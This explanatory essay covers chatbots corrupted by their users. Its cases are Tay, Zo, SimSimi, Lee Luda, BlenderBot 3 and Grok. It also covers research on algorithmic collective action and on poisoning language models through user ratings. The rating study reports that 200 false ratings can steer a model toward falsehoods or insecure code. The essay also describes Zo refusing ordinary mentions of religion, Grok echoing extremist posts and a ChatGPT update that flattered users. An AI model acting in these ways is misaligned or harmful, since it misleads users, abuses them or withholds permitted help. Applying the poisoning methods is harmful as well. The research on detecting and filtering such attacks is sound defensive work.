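BBC's *Tay* summed up Microsoft's position as "nurture, not nature", meaning that the fault lay with how people had treated Tay. eWeek likewise argued that Microsoft had failed to foresee only how depraved the open internet could be. The best argument for blaming the trolls is that they wrote the dictated tweets themselves, knew what the words meant and chose them to hurt people, while Tay understood none of it.

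The Future of Life Institute added a practical reason for judging the designers less harshly. Rules of politeness vary with the situation and the culture and change over time, so writing them all into a program in advance would be extremely difficult. Preventing a chatbot from learning anything bad from its users might also prevent it from learning much that is good.

Azhar countered that the attack was predictable. Users always push a new product to extremes, he told Business Insider (*Here's why Microsoft's teen chatbot turned into a genocidal racist*), and "any product manager knows that". He compared Tay to Boaty McBoatface, the name the British public was choosing for a research ship in an online poll that same month. Quinn argued that designers who don't ask how somebody could use their product to hurt people have failed. Thomas also blamed Microsoft, but he disagreed with its explanation,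 which he took to mean that it had not tested Tay enough against trolls. He thought the company had more likely failed to find and remove a leftover feature, which ordinary quality checks should have caught.

The difficulty of teaching politeness is a fair defence of a system that learns from conversation, but it does not excuse an unfiltered echo command. Microsoft could have foreseen, without knowing how to teach politeness, that strangers would misuse a command that published their words under its name. Responsibility for the dictated tweets is shared between the trolls who wrote them and Microsoft, which published them. The reply about Gervais is different because the user had asked an ordinary question and no troll is known to have supplied the answer. Unless the logs contain evidence that one did, the people who built Tay are responsible for that tweet.

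## Why later chatbots stopped learning live from users

Tay's failure in 2016 made chatbot developers more cautious, and Meta's researchers still cited it six years later as an example of what hostile users can do. But there is little evidence that Tay's parameters changed while it was online, so it may never have used online learning, the method its failure is often said to have ended in chatbots. Microsoft kept using conversations to improve its next chatbot, and the South Korean app SimSimi has let the public teach it replies since 2002. Developers of language models would also have reasons to freeze a released model even if every user were friendly.

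### Reasons to freeze a model

Before releasing a model, a developer can ask it thousands of questions and measure how often it gives false or offensive answers. For a frozen model, those results remain valid for as long as it is in use. If the model learned from every conversation, the results would be out of date as soon as people began using it, and the developer would have to keep repeating the tests.

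Faults are also easier to find and undo in a frozen model. When a user reports a bad reply, engineers can load the same parameters, enter the same conversation and look for the cause. If a new version is worse, the operator can restore the old one. A model that learns online might change thousands of times before anyone reads the complaint. The operator could save copies along the way, but restoring one would also discard anything useful the model had learned since.

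Continual training can also erase earlier skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A neural network uses the same parameters for many tasks, and training on a new example adjusts them to reduce the error on that example without protecting unrelated skills. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums involving the number one, then on sums involving two, and it quickly lost the ability to do the first set. A chatbot trained only on the day's small talk might likewise get worse at arithmetic. One remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones, which is easier in a large batch than after every message.

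Developers who explained their choices in public talked more about trolls than about forgetting. Lauren Kunze, chief executive of the chatbot company Pandorabots, told Quartz in *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* that the company's bots could remember details within a conversation, but that a human supervisor had to approve anything they retained for all users. She said this safeguard had stopped several attempts by 4chan users to corrupt Mitsuku, one of its chatbots. She did not say when Pandorabots adopted the rule, so it may be older than Tay. Meta's researchers also mentioned hostile users, but they wanted to compare each new version with earlier ones and let other scientists reproduce their work. It is unclear how much forgetting influenced either decision.

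### Zo's blocked topics

Microsoft released Zo in December 2016, nine months after Tay, and programmed it to avoid politics and religion. In 2018 the company told Quartz that Zo had had more than 100 million conversations and was still learning from them. It did not say whether this happened live. It described a team that methodically introduced new capabilities, which sounds more like staff using stored conversations to prepare updates. Either way, Microsoft had not given up learning from users, and the more visible change from Tay was in the topics Zo would discuss.

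Particular words triggered the blocks, whatever the context. When Quartz's reporter wrote that she sometimes got bullied, Zo replied with sympathy. When she wrote that she sometimes got bullied for being Muslim, it replied that it had no interest in chatting about religion. Zo also refused to discuss a bar mitzvah but gave a friendly answer to "We have church on Sunday." If a user persisted with a blocked topic, Zo ended the conversation. Microsoft had designed Zo for teenagers, so a mention of a bar mitzvah was more likely to come from an ordinary user than from a troll. After Quartz asked about the blocks, Zo's replies to some of the words became less harsh.

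The blocks also failed to keep Zo off these subjects. In 2017 a BuzzFeed News reporter asked it about healthcare, and Zo called the Quran "very violent" in its fourth message. Microsoft said that such replies were rare and that it had seen no coordinated attempt to corrupt Zo. The company had built Zo's personality from public conversations and some private chats, and the remark more likely came from that data than from trolls. Checking the user's question for forbidden words would not have helped, because the question was about healthcare.

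Zo lasted until 2019, far longer than Tay. It is hard to know how much the blocks helped, because there is no known attack on Zo like 4chan's on Tay.

### SimSimi's taught replies

Users can teach the chatbot SimSimi through its "teach" feature, by entering a phrase and the reply it should give when somebody else types that phrase. According to The Next Web (2016), SimSimi searches its database of replies and returns a random one, and it does not learn automatically from ordinary chat. Because it reuses stored text, a new reply can reach strangers without any model training.

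Random selection gives a few users a lot of control over the reply to a phrase that hardly anybody else has taught. Suppose 10,000 people have each taught SimSimi an answer to "hello" and five classmates add an insult each. A stranger who says hello has a 0.05% chance of seeing an insult. If the same five teach it insults as replies to another pupil's full name, which nobody else has entered, everyone who types the name will see one.

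SimSimi's first major scandal came in early 2012, when Thai users taught it to swear and to insult a former prime minister. The information minister warned that people who posted libellous remarks online could face prosecution even if SimSimi had generated them, according to The Nation's *Libel warning over sharp-tongued chat robot*. PRI (2012) reported that the developer agreed to accept a list of Thai curse words and erase them. A word list could not have removed every insult, and under continuing pressure the developer stopped supporting Thai. Fierce Network's *Who is responsible for the actions of a self-learning artificial intelligence (AI)?* noted that SimSimi then answered every Thai sentence with "I have no response" but still insulted Thai politicians in English.

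In Ireland, the victims were schoolchildren. According to The Irish Times' *SimSimi app linked to bullying suspends access to Irish users*, SimSimi had become the country's most downloaded app. Pupils used it to look up what others had taught it about them. In TheJournal.ie's *What is SimSimi and how has it been used* (2017), one mother said she had found abuse attached to the name of her teenage daughter, who had never installed the app. SimSimi told her to expect a 15-day wait for action on her complaint. Users could delete some replies themselves, but beyond a limit each deletion cost $1, so removing a reply was slower than teaching one and could cost more.

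SimSimi's developer suspended the service in Ireland on March 29, 2017. The City's *The digital playground bully* (2017) pointed out that the developer had warned in the Windows app store that SimSimi's replies were "totally taught by users and not intended by the developer". In April 2018 the developer suspended the app in Brazil after complaints that children were receiving sexual messages and death threats. By April 2026 it was back in Brazil's App Store.

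SimSimi still uses replies taught by its users. The company said on its App Store page in June 2026 that tens of millions of people had taught them by hand. It now restricts users by age, checks suspicious sentences against a content policy and acts against accounts that users report. But *Detecting Offensive Language in an Open Chatbot Platform* notes that people can evade word filters by misspelling words. The paper examined 6.25 million pairs of SimSimi messages and replies, and presented a detector that did better than existing ones. Still, a classmate can be cruel without using an offensive word, and software with no information about the girl being discussed would treat "everyone knows what she did" as harmless.

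### Lee Luda's borrowed messages

A chatbot can also repeat the words of people who didn't intend to train it. In December 2020, the South Korean company Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, on Facebook Messenger. Some users shared tips on drawing it into sexual conversations, and others published screenshots of its hostile remarks about lesbians and disabled people. Scatter Lab withdrew it after about three weeks.

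Lee Luda chose its replies from a database of private messages that people had submitted to another Scatter Lab app, which analysed their relationships. In April 2021 South Korea's privacy regulator fined the company 103.3 million won, about $90,000, partly for reusing the messages without proper consent. Scatter Lab had collected the messages before it released Lee Luda, so preventing the chatbot from learning after its release would not have removed the prejudice or private information already in them.

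### BlenderBot 3 and learning in batches

In August 2022 Meta made the most prominent public attempt since Tay to build a chatbot that improved through conversations with its users. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a 175-billion-parameter model that adults in the United States could use on a public website. The report's title says the model "continually learns", but a footnote explains that Meta would train it in successive large batches rather than update it live.

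Meta wanted conversations with the public because paying people to chat was expensive, and paid conversations might not reflect what ordinary users cared about. Users could give each reply a thumbs up or down, pick a reason for disliking it, and add a comment. Meta planned to publish the conversations of users who agreed, train new versions of the chatbot on them, and report how each version compared with earlier ones.

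Tests with paid workers had shown that feedback could improve a chatbot's replies. The workers judged 33% of replies from the previous model, BlenderBot 2, to be good. After training on detailed corrections, such as a better search query or a better choice of facts, the figure rose to 42%. A version that also used simple good-or-bad ratings reached 47%. These workers were following instructions and had little reason to sabotage the model, so the results show what cooperative users could teach it.

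The public gave less helpful feedback. In early data from the largest version, users liked 4% of its messages, disliked about 3% and left the rest unrated. A troll who rated every message would give about 14 times as many ratings per message as the average user. Paid workers who reviewed the ratings of a smaller version disagreed with 30% of the likes and 21% of the dislikes, though some of these disagreements may have been matters of taste.

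Users' messages were often poor training material too. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* that paid workers judged 31% of sampled messages to be low quality. Of those, 42% (about one in eight of the sample) were rude or inappropriate.

Meta carried out at least one round of its plan. In June 2023 it announced BlenderBot 3x, which it had trained on users' conversations and feedback. Meta reported that people preferred the new model to BlenderBot 3 and that it gave safer replies in difficult conversations.

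### Removing the trolls' examples

To learn from the public, Meta needed a way to separate useful feedback from sabotage. Ju and colleagues tested several methods on a benchmark called SafetyMix, in which a program learns to classify messages as safe or unsafe from simulated users' labels. The training set had only 200 messages, about ten per user. In the main test, half the data came from honest "helpers" and half from trolls who reversed 80% of their labels, so about 40% of the labels were false. The researchers tested each classifier on 1,000 correctly labelled messages, giving equal weight to its error rates on safe and unsafe ones.

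Per-example removal splits the training messages into several parts. For each part, it trains a classifier on the other parts and uses it to predict the labels in that part, so each prediction comes from a classifier that wasn't trained on that message. It then deletes every message whose label disagrees with the prediction and trains a final classifier on the rest. This can work because most labels are still true, so the predictions are usually more accurate than the trolls' labels.

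Per-user removal uses the same predictions but measures how often each user disagrees with them. If a user's disagreement rate exceeds a threshold, the program deletes everything that user supplied. The combined method first removes the data of the worst users this way, then deletes individual messages with suspicious labels from everyone else.

The soft version gives each message a score that depends partly on the user's record:

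score = α × trust in this label + (1 − α) × average trust in the user's other labels

Trust in a label is the probability that the classifier assigns to it, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much that trust counts relative to the average trust in the user's other labels. Suppose α is 0.5 and two users each label a message as safe when the classifier gives that label a probability of 0.6. If the first user's other labels average 0.9, the first label scores 0.75. If the second user's average 0.3, the second label scores 0.45. With a threshold of 0.5, the program keeps the first label and deletes the second.

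The error rates were:

| Method | Helpers only | 50% trolls |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 4% | 31% |
| Per-example removal | 5% | 19% |
| Per-user removal | 6% | 23% |
| Combined removal | 5% | 12% |
| Soft version | 4% | 15% |
| Perfect removal of false labels | 4% | 8% |

The combined method cut the damage most, though it did one percentage point worse when there were no trolls. Ju and colleagues thought that per-user removal did worse because it also threw away the trolls' correct labels. That may not be the full explanation, since their detection figures imply that per-user removal deleted fewer correct labels than per-example removal.

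All these methods discard some correct labels. The combined method found 83% of the false labels, but only 54% of the labels it deleted were false. With about 80 false labels among 200, it would have deleted roughly 120, more than 50 of them correct. A service with millions of ratings could tolerate such losses more easily, unless the deleted labels came mostly from one small group of users with unusual but sincere opinions.

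None of the methods helped against what the researchers call gaslight trolls, who submit only unsafe messages, choose ones that are hard to recognise and mark them all as safe. Without removal, the error rate was 21%. The combined method raised it to 28% and per-user removal to 38%. The training data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages, which may be why the classifier couldn't learn to recognise them. An organised group could easily adopt the trolls' tactic.

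Ju and colleagues also tried the approach on 527 messages from BlenderBot 3's public website. A version that considered each user's other messages identified troll-like messages better than one that judged each message separately. The team tested only detection and did not retrain a chatbot on the filtered messages. They also left open whether errors would build up if Meta repeated the process many times. The methods add a reason for learning in batches, because a program can't compare a user's labels with everybody else's until it has collected them all.

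### When most users are trolls

If trolls outnumber honest users and all give the same false labels, the classifier will learn from the trolls and treat the honest users as suspicious. Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, proposed having several users label each message and applying latent class analysis, a statistical method closely related to Dawid-Skene. The method sorts messages into two clusters using only the pattern of labels, not the text. As with Dawid-Skene, a troll who reverses nearly every label is as informative as an honest user.

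The labels alone still aren't enough to identify the safe cluster. Ilagan settled this by assuming that most messages are safe, as they should be if they come from a decent chatbot. The method can then get the right answer even when liars are in the majority.

In Ilagan's simulations, 50 users labelled 200 messages, with five users assigned to each message. In the most extreme case, 45 of the 50 were trolls who reversed 95% of their labels, while the honest users made mistakes 5% of the time. A majority vote would get only about 2% of the messages right, but Ilagan's method recovered the correct labels with high accuracy. When most users were trolls who labelled at random, the method did much worse, and sometimes worse than a majority vote, because their labels contained no pattern to exploit.

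The method requires at least twice as many messages as users, and every user must have used both labels. It has to leave out anyone who marks everything as safe, such as a gaslight troll, and leaving out too many people could make the calculation impossible. Collecting five labels per message also gives users five times as much work, and they might have to read parts of one another's private conversations.

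Ilagan's method assumes that most messages are safe, and he warned that this might fail by chance in a small batch. A group that could add its own messages might also make it fail on purpose, by submitting so much abuse that the unsafe cluster became the larger one. The method would then label the abuse as safe and the safe messages as abuse. Ilagan's trolls lied at the same rate about everything, but a group that told the truth except about one politician would look reliable, as selective liars do under Dawid-Skene. Ilagan did not have the computing resources to compare his method directly with Meta's.

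### Grok in July 2025

Even a frozen model can repeat what hostile users write if it reads their posts. On July 8, 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X, where it answers users who mention its account. Four days later xAI apologised and blamed a software update, not the underlying language model. It said that because of the update, Grok received each post with outdated instructions to reflect the post's tone and context, answer like a human and not be afraid of offending people.

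According to xAI, the instructions, which were active for 16 hours, led Grok to echo posts that contained extremist views. Tay's first appearance lasted about as long. Like Tay's "repeat after me" command, the instructions could turn one user's words into a public statement by the company's chatbot without changing any parameters. But Grok wrote its own replies instead of copying dictated text exactly as Tay did, so its training must also have played a part. Another model might have refused to imitate a neo-Nazi whatever its instructions said. xAI's explanation was also convenient for the company, which had just released a new model, and outsiders could not check it against the logs.

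xAI could delete the instructions without changing the model, which was simpler than retraining it. However, this did not remove the posts already online. Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", and users had turned the name into a popular joke. On July 9 xAI released a new version, Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found the joke and sometimes answered "MechaHitler". xAI acknowledged the problem on July 15 and said it had fixed it.

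## How large a group must be to steer a learning system

When a company retrains a model on data from its users, as Meta did with BlenderBot 3x, a group of users can influence the new version through its share of that data. Researchers call organised attempts to do this "algorithmic collective action". In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) calculated that a share well under 1% can be enough if the group uses a signal that hardly anyone else uses. Their calculation assumes a disciplined group and an operator that does nothing to stop it.

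### Share, signal and success

Suppose a website for freelancers trains a classifier to label each person's skills based on their résumé. A group of users adds an unusual dash after every 20 words of their résumés and labels each résumé "software developer". If the classifier learns to connect the dash with that label, it will apply the label to anyone who uses the dash, including people who can't program.

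The group's share, α, is the fraction of the training data that its members supply. The signal is the change they agree to make, here the dash. The success rate, S, is the probability that the retrained classifier gives the target label to a random résumé after the dash is added to it. S doesn't measure how the classifier labels résumés without the dash, so those labels may stay the same even when S is 100%.

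If members can change both the text and the label, the success rate is at least

S(α) ≥ 1 − [(1 − α)/α] × [((1 − ε)Δ + ε)/(1 − 2ε)] × ξ

The first fraction is the ratio of other people's data to the group's. The last term, ξ, is the share of ordinary résumés that already contain the signal. Δ measures competition from other labels. It is the largest amount by which another label's probability exceeds the target label's among ordinary résumés with the signal, and it ranges from 0, if the target is already the most likely label, to 1. ε measures how far the classifier departs from the label frequencies in its training data, and is 0 for a classifier that always picks the most frequent label.

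Suppose a website has 100,000 résumés, 500 of which belong to the group, so α is 0.5%. The dash appears in 0.01% of the others, or about ten résumés. With the strongest possible competition (Δ = 1) and a perfect classifier (ε = 0), the success rate is at least 1 − 199 × 1 × 0.0001, or 98%.

With these values, the formula amounts to 1 − 10/500, where 10 is the number of ordinary résumés that contain the dash and 500 is the number from the group. At worst, each of the ten cancels one of the group's. The remaining 99,490 make no difference, because the classifier can't learn what the dash indicates from résumés without it. The group has in effect created its own rarely used item, much as the Turkish trend sellers did best with phrases nobody had used before.

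A more common signal requires a much larger group:

| Ordinary résumés with the signal | Group share that guarantees 90% success | Members among 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 990 |
| 1% | 9.1% | 9,100 |
| 10% | 50% | 50,000 |

These are guarantees, so a smaller group might also succeed. Imperfect training lowers the guarantee slightly, from 98% to 97.5% for the group of 500 when ε is 0.1.

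Members may be unable to change the label, for example if the website tests people's skills itself. In that case only members who really have the target label add the dash. If every kind of résumé has at least a 10% chance of carrying that label, the guarantee for the same group falls to 82%.

A group might instead want the classifier to ignore a feature, such as the length of a video. This is much harder if the feature helps predict the label. If knowing the length changes the probability of a label by five percentage points on average, the corresponding formula guarantees 90% success only to a group that supplies half of the data.

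### Tests on résumés and playlists

Hardt and colleagues tested their predictions on 29,783 real résumés from a freelancing platform. They trained a small language model on 25,000 of them to predict which of ten IT skills each person had, and tested it on the rest. To simulate a group, they picked résumés at random, inserted the dash as a signal and changed the label. Across more than 2,000 training runs, the model consistently learned the signal when the group supplied well under 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés.

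When the researchers changed only the text, about 10% of the people with the target skill had to take part, or between 1% and 5% of the whole dataset. Even then, the model included the skill among its predictions but did not reliably rank it first. The spacing of the dashes made little difference. Training for fewer rounds protected the model somewhat, as the formula predicts, but it would also make an operator's classifier less accurate.

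In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) studied a group of fans who want a streaming service to recommend a little-known artist. The study is reprinted in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*. They took a public version of the model that the streaming service Deezer uses to suggest the next songs for a playlist, and trained it on a million playlists made by Spotify users between 2010 and 2017. Each simulated fan added one new song to one playlist.

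Where fans placed the new song in their playlists mattered a great deal. The model learns which songs tend to follow which and recommends only the few that fit best, so a weak connection with thousands of songs is useless. One method put the new song directly after the rarest song in each playlist. Nearly half of the songs in the data appeared only once, so a single fan could supply all the evidence about what should follow one of them. Larger groups did better by placing the new song just before popular ones, which concentrated their efforts on similar playlists.

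Baumann and Mendler-Dünner measured amplification, the share of test playlists for which the model recommended the song divided by the share of playlists that the group had edited. The last column multiplies the amplification by the group's share to show how many playlists this was:

| Playlists edited | Amplification, random position | Amplification, after the rarest song | Test playlists with the recommendation, after the rarest song |
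|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (0.02%) | 0 | 22.8 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 3.4 | 16.4 | 1.6% |
| 2,000 (0.2%) | 4.3 | 10.7 | 2.1% |

Small groups got their song recommended up to 40 times as often as an average song that appeared equally often in the data. The song was still recommended for only about one playlist in 200, though that could matter to a musician whom the service had never recommended. These groups may also need many members on a large service. If the group's share of playlists is what matters, a service with 100 million playlists would require 20,000 fans.

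To use the rare-song method, fans must know which songs are rare. The researchers showed that this can be estimated from the play counts on Spotify's website. A group with 1% of the playlists achieved over 85% of the amplification it would have had with perfect information, even though the counts dated from 2024 and the playlists were at least seven years older.

Both experiments were simulations using real résumés and playlists. No freelancers or fans took part, and the researchers did not change any live service. However, people have coordinated on live platforms. Hardt and colleagues mention social media users who shared screenshots of harmful posts so that the ranking algorithm would not promote the originals. Battiloro and colleagues mention #DeclineNow, a campaign among DoorDash couriers. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) points to a running list of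 such efforts, several of them by artists and gig workers. These cases are evidence that people will organise, but they don't confirm the percentages from the simulations.

### Mistakes, rivals and countermeasures

The assumptions in the original calculation favor the group. Every member follows the instructions exactly, no other group interferes, and the operator neither filters the data nor changes how it trains the model. The group also knows how common its signal is in everybody else's data.

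In *Sync or Sink*, Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) repeated the résumé experiment with members who made mistakes, such as using the wrong character. A group with 0.5% of the data succeeded almost every time if nobody made mistakes. When many members used the wrong character and also chose a random label, the group's success rate fell below 60%. Mistakes in the text alone lowered it much less.

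A small, careful group could beat a larger, less careful one. Karan and colleagues found that a group with 0.25% of the data and a 10% error rate did better than one with 0.5% and a 40% error rate. With 20,000 training résumés, the smaller group would have contributed 45 correct résumés and the larger one 60. The larger group's 40 faulty résumés probably weakened its signal. If the classifier treated the wrong characters as similar to the right one, the random labels on those résumés would have counted as evidence against the signal.

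If two rival groups use the same signal for different labels, both succeed much less often. This can happen even with different signals if the classifier treats them as similar. Battiloro and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to any number of groups and showed how each can calculate a guarantee on its success rate while knowing little about the others. The less a group knows, the more interference it has to assume. An opponent could interfere deliberately by joining a group's forum, learning its signal and submitting that signal with a different label.

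A group must also plan without knowing other people's data. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) describes how members can pool their own data to estimate in advance whether their plan will work. The error in these estimates shrinks with the square root of the number of members, so a group needs 100 times as many people to be ten times as precise. A group with 1% of a large platform's users can therefore plan better than one with 1% of a small platform's users, and Gauthier and colleagues conclude that larger platforms may be more vulnerable.

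Researchers have paid less attention to how operators might respond. *Crowding Out The Noise* (Battiloro et al., 2025) reports that collective action can be less successful when operators train with differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise and limits how much any one person's data can affect a model. This is plausible because a rare signal works only if the model learns a lot from a few examples. Companies use the technique to protect users' privacy, but it could also make it harder for users to influence the model as a group.

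An operator could also delete odd characters before training, which would have defeated the group in the résumé experiments. More general filters may not help as much. Meta's researchers tested a filter that uses a classifier to check each example's label and remove suspect examples. In the résumé experiments, that classifier would have been trained on most of the group's other résumés and might have learned the false signal from them. The playlists would be even harder to filter because each contains only one added song, although an operator might notice a new song that so often follows very rare ones.

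Finally, a group has to persuade people to join. In a simple model by Hardt and colleagues, joining has a cost c, and people who stay out get a fraction γ of the benefit. Joining is worthwhile only if the group's success rate exceeds c/(1 − γ). If full success is worth 1, the cost is 0.1 and outsiders get 80% of the benefit, a self-interested person joins only if the success rate exceeds 50%. If outsiders get 95%, joining is never worthwhile. A freelancer who learned about the dash could use it without contributing. This obstacle may be smaller for fans and for pranksters like those who rigged *Time*'s poll, because they often enjoy taking part.

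### Expression or deception

The formula gives the same result for 500 freelancers and one person with 500 accounts. Researchers also disagree about how to describe the people involved. Hardt and colleagues call their approach "decidedly not adversarial" and regard the members as legitimately pursuing their own interests. Gauthier and colleagues describe users who pool their data and agree on a strategy as "forming a cartel". That word suits fans who promote a song less well than drivers who jointly push up fares, since the drivers resemble sellers who fix a price and the fans have nothing to sell.

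Coordinated input can be defended as a form of expression. Platforms already treat users' behaviour as a statement of what they want, users never promised to act as if the platform weren't watching, and a playlist belongs to the person who made it. The platform isn't neutral either. In Baumann and Mendler-Dünner's data, the model gave 80% of its recommendations to 10% of the artists. One fan can't change that, so organising may be the only way to be heard, as it was for the bloggers who used a Google bomb to protest against a president.

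The objection is that the result misleads other users. A listener who gets a recommendation may assume that people with similar taste chose the song independently. The false "software developer" label is worse, because an employer might hire someone based on it. Hardt and colleagues suggest that people won't mind making small changes to their résumés. That is reasonable when the change is a dash, but it doesn't justify the false label, which is a lie about somebody's skills.

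Three tests help separate the cases: whether the accounts belong to different people acting for themselves, whether people who see the result can find out about the campaign, and whether the campaign harms anyone else.

| Case | Different people? | Disclosed? | Main harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fans add a song to their playlists | Yes | Only if they announce it | Other songs lose some recommendations |
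| Freelancers mark and mislabel résumés | Yes | No | Employers see false skills |
| Bloggers link "miserable failure" to Bush | Yes | Partly, on blogs and in the news | Useful pages fall in the results |
| Forum members vote swear words into Facebook | Apparently | No | Users see insults instead of messages |
| A seller makes a phrase trend in Turkey | No | No | Readers are misled and account owners lose control |

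The first test rules out the trend seller, who used other people's accounts to simulate a crowd. It would also rule out paid searchers, who are real people but have no interest in the phrases they type. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that one person with many playlists could use their method for private gain.

But the test doesn't rule out the pranksters on Facebook, who were probably real people voting as they wished. The objection to their campaign is that it harmed users who had to read the insults, but harm is a matter of degree. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner found that even when a group controlled more than 3% of the playlists, its song replaced one the listener would have wanted in less than 15% of cases, and no particular artist bore most of the loss. They also limited each fan to one change per playlist to keep the playlists enjoyable. Fake profiles made to promote a song don't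 need this limit, because nobody listens to their playlists.

Disclosure is the hardest test to apply. The volunteers who posted ready-made tweets for India's governing party were real people and may have believed every word, but readers could not tell that the party had organised the campaign. A public announcement would help, though a song recommendation has no obvious place for a note about the fans behind it. A group that depends on a secret signal also has a reason not to disclose it, since an operator that knows the signal can delete it. Fans who promote a song they like could tell everyone and still have some effect.

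Passing all three tests doesn't guarantee a fair result. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that popular artists could use the same strategy, and a star can recruit 20,000 fans far more easily than an unknown singer. If both campaigned openly with real supporters, the recommendations might become more unequal than before.

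## Language models trained on user ratings

The experiments on algorithmic collective action used a small résumé classifier and a music recommender. Chatbot companies retrain much larger models, often using the thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings that users give replies with one click. In 2025, researchers at MIT showed in simulations that one person's ratings could change a small language model's responses to all users. In April that year, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it made the chatbot flatter users. No one had attacked the system, and the company thought that ordinary users' ratings had probably contributed.

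### How a rating becomes training data

*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes how ChatGPT collected ratings in May 2023. Users could give a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, then tick boxes or write a comment. If they requested a second reply to the same message, ChatGPT asked whether the new reply was better, worse or the same. Anthropic's and Google's chatbots had similar features. OpenAI used feedback about false statements, along with other comparisons, to make GPT-4 less likely than GPT-3.5 to invent facts.

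Users can rate a single reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or compare two replies and choose the one they prefer. Comparisons give more information about quality because both replies answer the same message, whereas a thumbs-up may only mean that the question was easy. But users have to read two replies to make a comparison.

A company can use either kind to train a reward model, a separate program that predicts how much people will like a reply. For pairs, a common formula turns the two replies' scores into a probability:

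chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A reward model scores each reply, and the difference between two replies' scores predicts how likely a rater is to prefer one to the other. The predicted chance is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% for a reply that leads by one point and 88% for a reply that leads by two. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the ratings. The chatbot then writes several replies to each message, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

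The company can also skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the ratings. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does this with pairs. For each reply, it calculates r, the logarithm of the reply's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under a frozen copy from before training. Training then tries to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

loss = −ln [1 / (1 + e^−β(r of preferred reply − r of rejected reply))]

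At the start of training, both values of r are zero and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, doubling the preferred reply's probability and halving the rejected one's lowers the loss to 0.63. A related method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), works with ratings of single replies.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot partly on user ratings. Users of the Meta AI chatbot could put a heart on a reply, and did so for about 0.1% of messages. The team collected a million examples to train a reward model, and raised the share with hearts to 10% so that the model had enough of them to learn from. They then trained a chatbot using this reward model and two others, for helpfulness and safety, which relied on expert annotators. Because hearts are so rare, a user who put one on every reply would give them at about 1,000 times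 the average rate.

Between the click and the new release, an operator has several chances to intervene:

| Stage | What the operator can check or limit |
|---|---|
| Collecting ratings | Whether accounts look genuine, and how many ratings each may contribute |
| Building the training set | Near-identical messages, or sudden interest in an obscure subject |
| Combining signals | How much ratings count compared with expert judgements |
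| Testing the new model | Answers to a fixed set of questions, and the reactions of a small group of users |
| After release | Complaints and odd replies, with the previous version ready to restore |

### Two hundred false ratings

Earlier studies of poisoned preference data usually assumed that the attacker could write both the user's message and the model's reply. Hillel and colleagues gave their simulated attacker only the message box and rating buttons that every user has. The attacker sent messages that led the model to sometimes state a falsehood and sometimes the truth, and approved the falsehood whenever it appeared.

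Most of the experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and the team checked its results on another open model, Qwen 2.5-7B. In the standard setup, the team trained the model with KTO on 2,000 rated replies. The attacker supplied 200 of these, or 10%, and the rest came from a public dataset that stood in for ordinary users' feedback. The team then asked the retrained model about the attacker's subject without using any of the attacker's instructions.

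They tried three kinds of falsehood. One was an invented African animal called a wag. Another was false financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 stock index. The third was computer code that works but doesn't verify the identity of the website it contacts, which could let a criminal intercept data. The table shows how often the retrained model gave the attacker's answer:

| Subject | Choosing between two answers | Answering an open question |
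|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 65% | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 81% | No clear effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

Before the attack, the model chose the false answer about the animal 5% of the time and the false news 34% of the time. The 53% for code means little by itself, because guessing between two answers would give 50%. The 60% is more worrying because the model wrote that code itself, as it would for a real programmer.

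The retrained model did about as well as before on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning. An operator who checked only overall quality would therefore have had no reason to hold it back.

Adding ordinary ratings did little to weaken the attack. With 100 false ratings about financial news and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false answer 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the ordinary ratings concern other subjects and so don't cancel the false ones. The same was true of résumés without the unusual dash. A wag is an extreme case of a thinly used item, because no honest user has reason to ask about one.

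### How far this is from a commercial chatbot

The attack was much weaker on open questions, the kind people usually ask chatbots. For the animal and the financial news, even 2,000 false ratings out of 5,000 did not change the model's answers. In a preliminary test with 5,000 false ratings out of 10,000, the model gave the attacker's answer 16% of the time. The researchers think it is easier to make a model favour something it already does occasionally, such as writing careless code, than to make it contradict what it has learned. When they put falsehoods directly into the training data, as an insider could, the model repeated them in 93% of its answers to open questions.

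The training method also mattered. With DPO, the paper reports only 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open questions. It calls these effects comparable to KTO's, but they are far smaller than the 65% for the invented animal. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) also found limited effects from DPO, in a test of poisoned training data that did not involve user ratings. With 10% of the pairs poisoned, the attack succeeded 30% of the time on one model and 7% on another. Both models had learned to prefer the attacker's reply on nearly all the poisoned pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to the replies they wrote.

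An attack on a commercial pipeline would face further obstacles. The MIT team trained small models directly on the ratings, without a reward model, a competing signal for accuracy or a filter. Their lowest share of false ratings was about 1%, whereas 200 false ratings in a set as large as Meta's would be 0.02%. Those 200 might still be enough if the absolute number matters rather than the share, but the experiments did not test this. The researchers acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not evaluate, and they informed major providers of the attack.

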